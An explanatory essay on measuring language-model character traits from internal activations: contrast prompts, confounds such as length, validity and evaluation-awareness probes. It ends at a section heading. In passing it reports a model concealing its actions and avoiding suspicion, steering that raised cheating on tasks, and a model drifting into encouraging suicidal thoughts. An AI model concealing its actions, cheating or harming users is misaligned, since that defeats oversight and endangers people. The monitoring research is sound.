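# How layer choice, topic and style can distort readings of an AI model's character from its internal activations

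## How a trait readout is built and what could make it wrong

A trait readout is a number for how strongly a language model is showing a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or agreeableness. Questionnaires and graded answers try to measure the same thing from the model's words, while a trait readout uses the numbers the model computes in producing those words. Researchers look for a direction among these numbers that runs from the absence of the trait towards its presence, called the trait direction, and then measure how far the model's numbers for a new text lie along it. Most researchers follow a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". A trait readout is a type of probe, which is a simple classifier or direction that predicts a property from a model's internal activity. Researchers build probes for lying,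 or for whether a model has recognised a test, in much the same way.

Such scores are of practical interest because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), so checks on the written text alone may catch less. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore wants monitoring that inspects internal activity directly.

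A score computed from a model's internal activations can still measure something other than the intended trait. If the examples that show the trait also differ in subject, tone or length from the examples that lack it, the direction may track those differences instead. A confound is a property that varies with the trait in the data and can produce the same score.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

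A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The running total is called the residual stream, and most readouts take their activations from it.

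Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, according to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026). A 300-token answer therefore produces about 30 million numbers, which a readout reduces to one. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 3,584 axes. A trait direction is an arrow in that space, and usually no single axis represents the trait.

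Since all the layers write to the same stream, an activation carries the subject under discussion, the grammar of the sentence, the tone and the likely next word, and character is only a modest part of it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for hundreds of characters, such as bards and consultants, in three open models. The main components of these directions explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in ordinary assistant answers. They think the rest probably has to do with the content and syntax of the answers. So about two-thirds or more of the variation lies outside these components, and any of it could leak into a carelessly made direction.

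### From contrast prompts to a score

The procedure begins with contrast prompts, paired instructions that elicit and suppress the trait. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses them to build a tool that shows chatbot designers what personality their instructions are likely to produce. For empathy, the model Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation. In one pair, the first prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the second asks for detachment, "dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". Haiku also wrote 40 situations to respond to, such as a close friend losing a job.

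By this point the researcher has made several decisions, including what to contrast the trait with. Karny and colleagues use its opposite, while *BILLY* (2025), which builds directions for professional roles, uses a plain "helpful assistant" prompt. A direction built against a neutral prompt also captures whatever changes when the model takes on any role. Using an opposite assumes that the two traits lie on one line, which they may not. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a direction for altruism and found that answers under selfish instructions scored about the same as answers under no instruction. They suggest that either the model was self-interested to begin with or selfishness and altruism do not share an axis.

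The wording of the prompts also determines whose trait the direction represents. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts one direction from a model that shows the trait and another from a model responding to a user who shows it. A readout that mixes up the two directions would score a model as hostile because its user was hostile. Researchers disagree about how much scores depend on the contrast prompts more generally, though *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes) still worked well when different models had written the prompts.

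Next, the model answers every question under every prompt. In the empathy case, this gave 400 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Both sides answer the same questions, so the topics match, but the answers can still differ in length, layout and vocabulary. Refusals can also cause problems. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" direction from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because it refused every prompt that asked for evil, leaving no positive examples. Partial refusal is more troublesome because it is harder to notice than complete refusal, and the remaining examples may come mainly from questions on which the trait is mild.

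An AI judge then filters the responses. The judge is a language model that scores how strongly each response shows the trait. Karny and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate responses from 0 to 100, and kept empathetic-side responses that scored above 50 and detached-side responses that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026), which studied seven traits with 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, also required a coherence score of at least 50. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) consider the filter necessary, especially for partly trained models that often fail to follow the description of a character. The drawback is that the choice of examples used to define the direction depends partly on how the judge understands the trait, including its errors.

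Now comes the arithmetic. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses on each side, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here v is the trait direction, h+ is the activations from responses that show the trait, and h− is the activations from responses that don't. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common on average and keeps every average difference between them, so v mixes the trait with any other differences.

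Researchers disagree about which tokens to average. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions, from the prompt's tokens, the response's tokens and the prompt's last token, and used the one from the response. According to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the last prompt token captures the context before the model starts writing, and the response average captures the answer as expressed. The last prompt token may therefore reflect the instruction more than any behavior that follows from it, and the response average may reflect the style of the prose. The choice also affects steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a study of the Big Five personality traits, directions from the prompt average steered the model reliably, but directions from the prompt's last token did not.

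Each layer has its own v, so researchers have to choose one. Wu and Henriksson used a layer about halfway up for all traits. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose for each trait the layer where steering raised the trait most while the text stayed coherent. That is a sensible way to choose a layer for changing behaviour, but the same layer may not be good for measuring it. Karny and colleagues looked for the layer that measured best. They had Haiku write 25 new system prompts per trait at five intended strengths, and chose layer 20, where the scores followed the intended strength most closely. Intended strength accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in scores for empathy, formality and three other traits, just over half for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. The fit is good for most of the traits, but Haiku had also written the contrast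 prompts, so some of the fit may come from Haiku describing a trait such as empathy in similar ways in both sets of prompts. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the fit look better than it is, unless the final test uses fresh data.

With v and a layer in hand, the researcher can score any new text:

score = h·v / |v|

The dot product h·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v. The score is how far the activation h reaches in the direction of v. Sun and Zhang averaged over the tokens of the response and did not divide by |v|, which makes scores for two traits hard to compare. Karny and colleagues built their directions from responses but read the score at the last token of a system prompt, before any response exists. They treated a positive score as presence of the trait and a negative one as its opposite. This is convenient for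 a display, but the formula does not make zero a neutral point, because an activation contains a large part unrelated to the trait that can push the score either way.

### A direction that follows length

A toy case makes the danger concrete. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. The first tracks how much a text flatters its reader, and the second tracks its length in hundreds of tokens. (A real model has no such labelled axes, which is why the problem is hard to see there.) Under the sycophantic prompts the model writes warm, expansive answers of about 600 tokens, and their mean activation is (4, 6). Under the candid prompts it writes about 200 tokens, with a mean of (1, 2). Then

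v = (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4) and |v| = √(9 + 16) = 5

so a text with activation (x, y) scores (3x + 4y)/5. An auditor might put the cut-off at 4.7, halfway between the two sets.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer under sycophantic prompts | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Average answer under candid prompts | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Neutral account of how bridges are built, 800 tokens | (1, 8) | 7.0 |
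| Flattering reply, 200 tokens | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

The account of bridges contains no more flattery than the candid answers but scores almost as high as the sycophantic ones. The short flattering reply is misread as candid. If the answers in both sets had been 400 tokens long, the sycophantic and candid means would have been (4, 4) and (1, 4), and the direction would have been (3, 0). The account of bridges would then have scored 1 and the flattering reply 4, which is the right order.

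The obvious tests miss this error. Fresh answers to the same contrast prompts would separate perfectly, because they would also differ in length. Steering would succeed too. Adding v to a candid answer at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), and a judge would correctly report more flattery, because v does contain the trait. But v also contains length, which has the greater weight in this example.

The same is true of any confound. If v is the sum of a trait part t and a confound part c, the score is (h·t + h·c)/|v|, so either term can make a text's score high. Averaging over tokens does not remove the second term, because long answers contain kinds of text that short ones leave out, such as worked examples and closing offers of help.

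Length can also affect real readouts, though not always in the same direction as in the toy case. Karny and colleagues noticed that among system prompts with equivalent content, shorter ones had scores of greater magnitude.

However, unbalanced data alone does not show that a score is confounded. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a method for locating social bias in attention heads, which are small components inside a model's layers. The unfair responses in its data averaged 25 tokens and the fair ones 49. Length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.835. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A series of correlational checks suggested that length explained the head scores, but a further test rejected that explanation. The study concerns bias rather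 than a character trait, but the same caution applies to trait readouts.

Some researchers try to keep unrelated features of the text from affecting the readout. For each of the Big Five traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences that match in length, topic and syntax. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions rather than traits in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find a direction for each of 171 emotions, they averaged activations over stories about that emotion, starting from the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average across emotions. Because matters unrelated to emotion could still affect the scores, they also found the directions that explained half of the variation in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts and removed these from the emotion directions. They still expected some confounds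 from the stories to remain.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, and their terms "reliability" and "validity" apply here. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The toy direction is perfectly reliable, since repeating the procedure would always return (3, 4), but it has low validity as a measure of sycophancy.

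Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) treat stability and validity as separate questions in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, a study of occupational roles such as corporate lawyer and law professor. These roles are not character traits, but a similar subtraction yields their directions. The researchers extracted each role's direction 30 times, randomly split the extractions into halves and compared the halves by their cosine, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was above 0.99 in every setting. They do not take this as proof of validity, since a stable direction could still blend with neighbouring roles or mainly reflect the job's subject matter. To guard against the latter, they asked every role the same questions, from its own field and from the others', and subtracted the model's default activation on each question.

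*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses "convergent validity" to mean agreement between different assessments of the same psychological property. For a trait readout, the other assessment might be a blind human rating or a record of what the model did. Two assessments can use the same name for a trait and still disagree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two tools that derive psychological profiles from people's posts. The tools' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, although the overall shape of a post's profile agreed well, at 0.71. The higher figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, since profiles can agree in shape simply because most posts have similar ones.

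Measures of different traits should also not agree too strongly, a property called discriminant validity. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three criteria to personality scores for models that play the part of users. First, scores for the same trait from two methods should correlate above zero. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. Third, it should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, where quirks of the method can push the scores together. Of 360 tests, 99% passed the first criterion, 79% the second and 71% the third. Those scores come from text, not activations, but readouts could have the same problem. If the directions for empathy and sycophancy both pick up response length, their scores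 will rise and fall together even when the traits themselves do not.

### What auditors want from the score

Auditors have three main uses for such measurements, and a confound does different damage in each.

The first is to compare models. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose readouts as a replacement for personality questionnaires, whose results shift with small changes of wording. Since activations from two models do not share a common scale, they locate each model's ordinary answers between its own two extremes:

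coefficient = (mean(h0) − mean(h−))·v / (v·v)

where h0 stands for activations under a neutral prompt. The result is 0 at the suppressed end and 1 at the elicited end, and it sets a position between the average scores that an AI judge gave the two extremes. This repairs the missing zero point and leaves the confound where it was. In the toy case, a model whose ordinary answers are plain but long, at (1, 8), would receive 24/25, or 0.96, and would count as thoroughly sycophantic. Zeng and colleagues compare two open models on 53 traits by another route, using the judge's ratings without steering and the gain when they steer. Their comparison depends on trait directions but not on a projected score.

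The direction that represents a trait can change as a model trains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at successive stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training, but the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. An auditor who uses the same direction throughout may therefore misread early versions of the model, while one who extracts a new direction at each stage may get readings that aren't comparable. The overall size of the activations also varied substantially over training, which can change a raw projection even when the model's character stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues corrected for size when they steered the model, and a readout would need a similar correction.

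The third use is to monitor a conversation as it happens. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over each turn and projected them onto the Assistant Axis, which runs from other characters to the model's default helpful persona. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis reduced the harm, which is good evidence that the axis is related to the model's behavior. But coding and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures drew them away. Topic and persona therefore changed together, and an auditor cannot tell from the projection alone how much of a drop is due to each.

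## The case for trusting trait readouts

Supporters of trait readouts accept that a direction can pick up topic or style, but they argue that a confound would have to explain every result the direction produces, which becomes harder as the tests become more varied. For example, text length might explain a high score on one set of texts, but not why the score would change when only the meaning of a prompt changes, or why adding the direction to the activations would alter what the model chooses.

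The fullest evidence of this kind comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The study examined emotions, which come and go within a conversation, while a character trait should last, so its results don't automatically apply to traits. But the researchers found the directions for emotions by subtracting average activations, as others do for traits, and tested them in several independent ways.

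### Changing only a number

Claude wrote the stories used to derive the 171 emotion directions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, subtracting the average across emotions should remove most of the effect of topic. The researchers also read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to confirm that they expressed the intended emotion.

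Stories matched by topic can still differ in other ways. Frightened characters have racing hearts whether the story is about a wedding or a job interview. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction with newly generated stories on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Sixteen directions for fear and similar emotions responded most strongly to much the same passages, with only 72 distinct peaks among the 320 entries in their top-20 lists. Hollowell compares the whole group to a single detector of racing hearts.

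Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions respond to meaning or only to words by writing prompts in which a single number changes. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. The researchers read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and the emotion scores changed with the dose. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more of the drug. The score for "terrified" was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the rest of the prompt was identical and cheerful.

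This is strong evidence that the direction tracks more than surface features. Topic, format, register and length stay fixed, so a direction that followed only these would give the same score at every dose. However, the test does not show that the direction ignores surface features when they vary. The toy direction (3, 4) from the previous section, which mixes flattery with length, would pass because more flattery raises its score when length is held constant.

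The test also doesn't show which part of the meaning affects the score. An overdose is frightening, but it is also a medical emergency and a reason for an assistant to refuse the request. The researchers attribute the "terrified" score on the user's words to the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear.

### Predicting and changing preferences

The next test compared the scores with the model's choices. The researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They had Claude choose between every pair of activities in both orders, 4,032 pairings in all, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rate players from their wins and losses. In separate prompts, they asked how Claude would feel about each activity and read the emotion directions on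 the words describing it. Activities with higher Elo ratings tended to score higher on "blissful" (r = 0.71) and lower on "hostile" (r = −0.74).

They then split the activities into two halves, steered one half by adding an emotion direction to the activations on its words, and ran the choices again. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions they tried, the size of the steering effect closely followed the direction's earlier correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

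Supporters consider this the central result. Preferences come from the model's own choices, so the agreement cannot have come from how an AI judge scores bliss. Adding a direction that only correlated with preference, and that the model did not use, should have had little effect. The directions that best predicted preference also changed it most, as one would expect if both tests were detecting the same thing.

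It is less clear what that thing is. Suppose that each emotion direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

v_i = a_i·g + u_i

Here g is the direction from bad to good, a_i is how much of g emotion i contains, and u_i is whatever distinguishes that emotion from others that are equally pleasant. If only g affects choices, both the correlation with preference and the steering effect will still grow with a_i, so the 35 points will lie close to a line. The result is therefore good evidence that the directions contain something evaluative that the model uses, but weaker evidence that the "blissful" score measures bliss in particular. The activities also range from helpful to plainly harmful, so a direction for harmfulness would have predicted the choices too.

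The kind of readout that seemed to measure liking in one study seemed to measure excitement in later results from Anthropic. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In that report, emotion scores on preferred tasks correlated with the intensity of the emotion (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but only weakly and inconsistently with its pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the scores reflected engagement more than positive feeling.

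### Does it work on ordinary text?

Stories and templates are artificial, so supporters also check directions on text written for other purposes. Hollowell ran the Gemma directions over 47,274 documents. Each of the 171 directions scored its own stories at least one standard deviation above ordinary text, and the typical gap was about two standard deviations. The highest-scoring passages mostly expressed the matching emotion, with odd exceptions such as a patent for a combustion engine that ranked near the top for both "desperate" and "surprised". The directions did worse on single tokens. For 52.6% of them, the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% of random directions.

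The method therefore works on another company's model, at least for finding emotional passages. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) also recovered the ordering of emotions from pleasant to unpleasant in two smaller open models. How well they recovered the ordering from calm to intense depended on which model had written the stories.

In the original study, Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a different probe to detect the emotion a speaker has throughout a dialogue, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, where guessing would give about 7%. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it scored highest had little visible emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. This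 failure helps the case for the other directions, because it shows that a probe can fail the check on ordinary text. It is less encouraging for trait readouts, because a lasting emotional state is the closest thing to a character trait that the study tried to read, and the probe for it failed that check despite scoring well above chance on held-out dialogues.

### Evidence on personality and other traits

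Tests on character itself are simpler. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. Its ratings gave each character five trait scores, and its short explanations became the character's description. The model then used each description to answer ten everyday questions in character, and the researchers used linear regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score.

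In a test that prompted the model with adjectives psychologists associate with one end or the other of each trait, the directions separated the two groups cleanly, most of all in the middle and late layers. This answers the worry that a direction captures only the wording of a questionnaire, and using graded scores avoids having to choose an opposite for each trait. But Llama supplied both the personality scores and the activations, so the directions show how Llama represents an extravert. The regression also used activations averaged over all characters with the same score, which made the fit more stable by smoothing out individual differences. An auditor who examines a single model cannot average in this way.

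The directions were much less effective for steering the model than for reading its traits. When the model had to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best, steering could move its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering in either direction had no visible effect. In open-ended answers, the researchers saw little change at any steering strength, though they had no good way to measure it.

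A finer-grained test is whether scores rise gradually as a trait gets stronger. Karny and colleagues scored prompts that Claude Haiku had written at five intended strengths, and for most traits the scores rose with the intended strength. A direction that only distinguished extreme cases would not have produced such an orderly rise. The fit was poor for hallucination, which Karny and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of eliciting it on demand. They add that refusals may have left fewer examples for traits related to safety.

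However, Haiku wrote these prompts to produce the trait, and the score comes from the prompt alone, so a readout could do well by detecting that the prompt asks for flattery. It might not detect flattery that nobody asked for, which is what matters most to an auditor. Such flattery also matters to chatbot designers. Karny and colleagues motivate their tool with the example of a designer who asks for a supportive chatbot and gets a sycophantic one. A test of that case would take prompts that never mention the trait, measure how sycophantic the resulting conversations are, and check whether the scores predicted it.

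The difference affects how to interpret their experiment with 80 users. Participants guessed how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, and for 11 of the 15 traits analysed, the guesses differed systematically from the readout. The researchers conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. That conclusion holds only if the readout matches the chatbot's behaviour. Where it doesn't, some participants' guesses may have been more accurate than the readout.

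Ma and colleagues offer stability as another reason for trust. They argue that questionnaires measure the role that a prompt calls for. Their activation-based Big Five scores moved much less when they varied the questionnaire or gave the model a role to play. This stability is useful for comparing models, since an unstable score cannot measure a stable trait well. However, it shows that the scores are reliable, not that they are valid. The method also still depends on role play, because prompted performances define both ends of the scale. Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why trait directions can be added and subtracted roughly like ordinary vectors. The account assumes that small movements along a direction raise the trait in proportion, so it is not independent evidence that the direction represents the trait.

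### Directions built from personas

A probe that has learned the quirks of one dataset should do badly on another. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used this to test whether directions built from personas capture something more general. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. For sycophancy, they used five sycophantic personas, such as a flatterer, and five non-sycophantic ones, such as a blunt adviser. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the main directions along which the personas differed. The first direction cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones.

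The researchers then tested ten other datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy. They gave a probe only three numbers for each text, its positions along the three main persona directions, and trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. In most pairings, this probe did better than one trained on raw activations, with the largest gains where the raw probe had transferred poorly. It sometimes did worse when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, as would be expected if the raw probe had relied on quirks shared by those texts. Directions built from both kinds of persona together also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

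Part of such a gain could come from giving the probe fewer numbers to work with. The training sets held between 84 and 599 examples, and a probe given thousands of numbers per activation can easily find accidental patterns in sets that small. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared their method with random directions and with the main directions of the datasets. This is the right kind of control, but in the separate deception and sycophancy tests the match was imperfect because the random version used one dimension and the probe used three.

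This result addresses dataset-specific confounds more directly than any other result on character, but it cannot rule out a confound that all the datasets share. Flatterers are warm and blunt advisers are not, so a direction built from them may partly track warmth. If sycophantic answers are also warmer in every test set, that direction will transfer very well. The sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Persona directions narrowed the gap, but a single sycophancy score may still combine two different behaviours. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such groups reflect distinct states of the model or how they built the directions.

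### From steering to measurement

Many supporters reason that if steering a model with a direction makes it more sycophantic, then the direction represents sycophancy, and a projection onto it measures how sycophantic the model is. There is plenty of evidence for the premise that steering can change a model's traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions taken from very early in a model's training were largely effective at steering the finished chat model, which would be surprising if the directions were accidents of one dataset.

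The second step does not follow. Steering shows what happens when researchers add a direction and change nothing else, but a readout has to work on activations in which everything else varies too. The toy direction could therefore steer the model towards flattery and still give a wrong reading for the account of bridges.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far the two uses come apart. They worked with truthfulness and sentiment in three open models, so their results are not about character traits. But one of the directions they tested was the difference between two averages, which is how researchers build trait directions. They compared it with a whole family of alternatives:

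w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (mean(h+) − mean(h−))

Σ records how widely the activations vary among texts of the same kind, for example among true answers. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, w points the same way as the plain difference of averages. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to anything that varies widely among texts of the same kind, since such features are less useful for telling the kinds apart.

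In the toy case, the plain difference was (3, 4), which put more weight on length than on flattery. Suppose that among answers of the same kind, flattery and length vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. With λ at zero, the formula divides each entry by its variance, giving (3/1, 4/4) = (3, 1). Without rescaling, the average sycophantic answer now scores 18 and the average candid one 5, so the cut-off is 11.5. The long account of bridges scores 11 and the short flattering reply scores 14, so both now fall on the correct side of the cut-off.

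The results in real models were similar. The best readouts had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of averages. The best steering directions were closer to the plain difference in all six combinations of model and concept. To compare steering effects fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best readout had 21% to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect for truthfulness but steered about as well for sentiment, so reading and steering do not always conflict. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the separation between reading and steering directions appeared in 59 of 60 cases.

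This is a problem for trait readouts because the standard recipe yields the kind of direction that works well for steering traits but less well for reading them. It is uncertain how large the problem is for traits, since Sadeghi and Becker read a single token and most trait readouts average over a whole response. The formula also doesn't remove confounds in general. If nearly all the sycophantic answers in the toy case had 600 tokens and nearly all the candid ones had 200, length would vary little within each set, so the formula would give it even more weight. The readout would then separate those answers almost perfectly but perform worse than before on anything else.

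A direction can also detect a property well but fail to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of place separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers. Another direction made the model decline to answer but detected invented names only weakly. For output format, one direction both detected and controlled the model's choice. These experiments did not test character, but they show that how well a direction steers does not establish how well it reads. Poor steering in the Big Five study is therefore no reason to think that its directions read personality badly.

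Steering can be sound evidence when an auditor wants to know how a model behaves under steering. Zeng and colleagues use it this way, classifying traits by how a model's behaviour responds to stronger steering.

Even a clear effect on behaviour may have more than one explanation. Peiris argues that emotion directions may represent the situation a model is in, such as running out of options under pressure, rather than an emotion. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories would also capture the situation, and adding it would change the model's behaviour. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating on tasks although the text showed no desperation, which Peiris takes as a sign that desperation is not the cause. This evidence is not decisive, because a state can affect behaviour without showing in the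 text. That possibility is the main reason for reading activations. A result from the Mythos Preview report is harder to explain in terms of emotion. Directions for negative emotions such as paranoia reduced destructive actions, but so did a direction for perfectionism, a personality trait. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

To separate the two explanations, Peiris proposes running the emotion readouts on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a different tool that breaks activations into many narrower features, and found features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If the emotion scores stay flat while those features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss the behaviour, even if its directions work well for steering the model.

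## The case that a readout measures its own construction

Supporters usually test one direction, built from one set of contrast prompts. Critics ask whether another researcher would get the same score for the same trait using differently worded prompts. If not, the score depends partly on the wording, and a difference between two models' scores may only mean that the models respond differently to that wording.

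The fullest test of this idea concerns a probe for test recognition rather than for a character trait. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built the probe the same way a trait direction is built, by taking the difference between average activations on text that suggests an evaluation and on text that suggests ordinary use. In one example pair, both texts ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and they differ only in the answer, yes or no.

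Two later studies used this kind of probe to compare models of different sizes, and their results conflict. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored 15 models from four families and found that larger models scored higher. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, scored 11 models from three families. Scores fell with size in the Gemma 2 family, while in Qwen2.5 they rose, then fell, then partly recovered.

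### One task text, 36 directions

The method calls for prompts that announce an evaluation but doesn't specify which ones. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, therefore wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation, such as a trial under human supervision. Six more present it as ordinary use, such as a private chat or a job the model is halfway through. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary one gives 36 pairs, and each pair yields a direction. The task text was identical to the byte in every framing, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framings.

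Noël scored the directions on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's size). The test set was 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labelled as testing or deployment. At every layer the direction separates the two groups with some AUROC, and the score is the largest distance from chance at any layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

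A score of 0 means separation no better than chance, and 0.5 means perfect separation. The formula ignores the sign, so a direction that separates the groups perfectly but in reverse also scores 0.5.

The table shows three of the 36 pairs. Each contrasts the same evaluation framing, the supervised trial, with a different ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

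| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |

A researcher who happened to choose the private chat would report that smaller models recognise tests better, while one who chose the agent would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

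Four points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance. To check for this, Noël split the test prompts into random halves 20 times and calculated the trend for every pair of framings in each half. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for each half having only half the prompts. Each pair of framings therefore has its own trend, which does not depend on the choice of test prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so the check cannot show that four other models of the same sizes would follow the same trend.

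Noël later repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. Both positive and negative trends appeared again, but the split was less even. On OLMo-2, 83% of the pairs gave a positive trend, so most researchers choosing one pair would have reached the same conclusion.

### How far apart the directions lie

Noël also compared the directions themselves, in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token gave similar figures (0.98 and 0.35), so the gap was not just because the framings supply most of the tokens in the average.

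The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of directions that share one of their two framings. In Noël's breakdown, 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all of them, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. Two directions with no framing in common should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the 36 directions do share something. It may be the idea of a test, or something else that evaluation framings tend to mention, such as people watching.

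The figure of 0.9995 is less impressive than it looks, because every task text used the same framing word for word. That made a single text enough to recover nearly the whole direction (cosine 0.99). In the contrast pairs that Manek released, the wording varies between pairs, and a direction from one pair had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set.

High agreement between two halves of a dataset therefore means little unless the researcher reports how they differed. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), which studies directions for sentiment, keeps each topic within one half so that shared topics cannot inflate the agreement. The interpretation of the cosines above 0.99 that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found for occupational roles also depends on how the halves differed.

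### Generalizability theory

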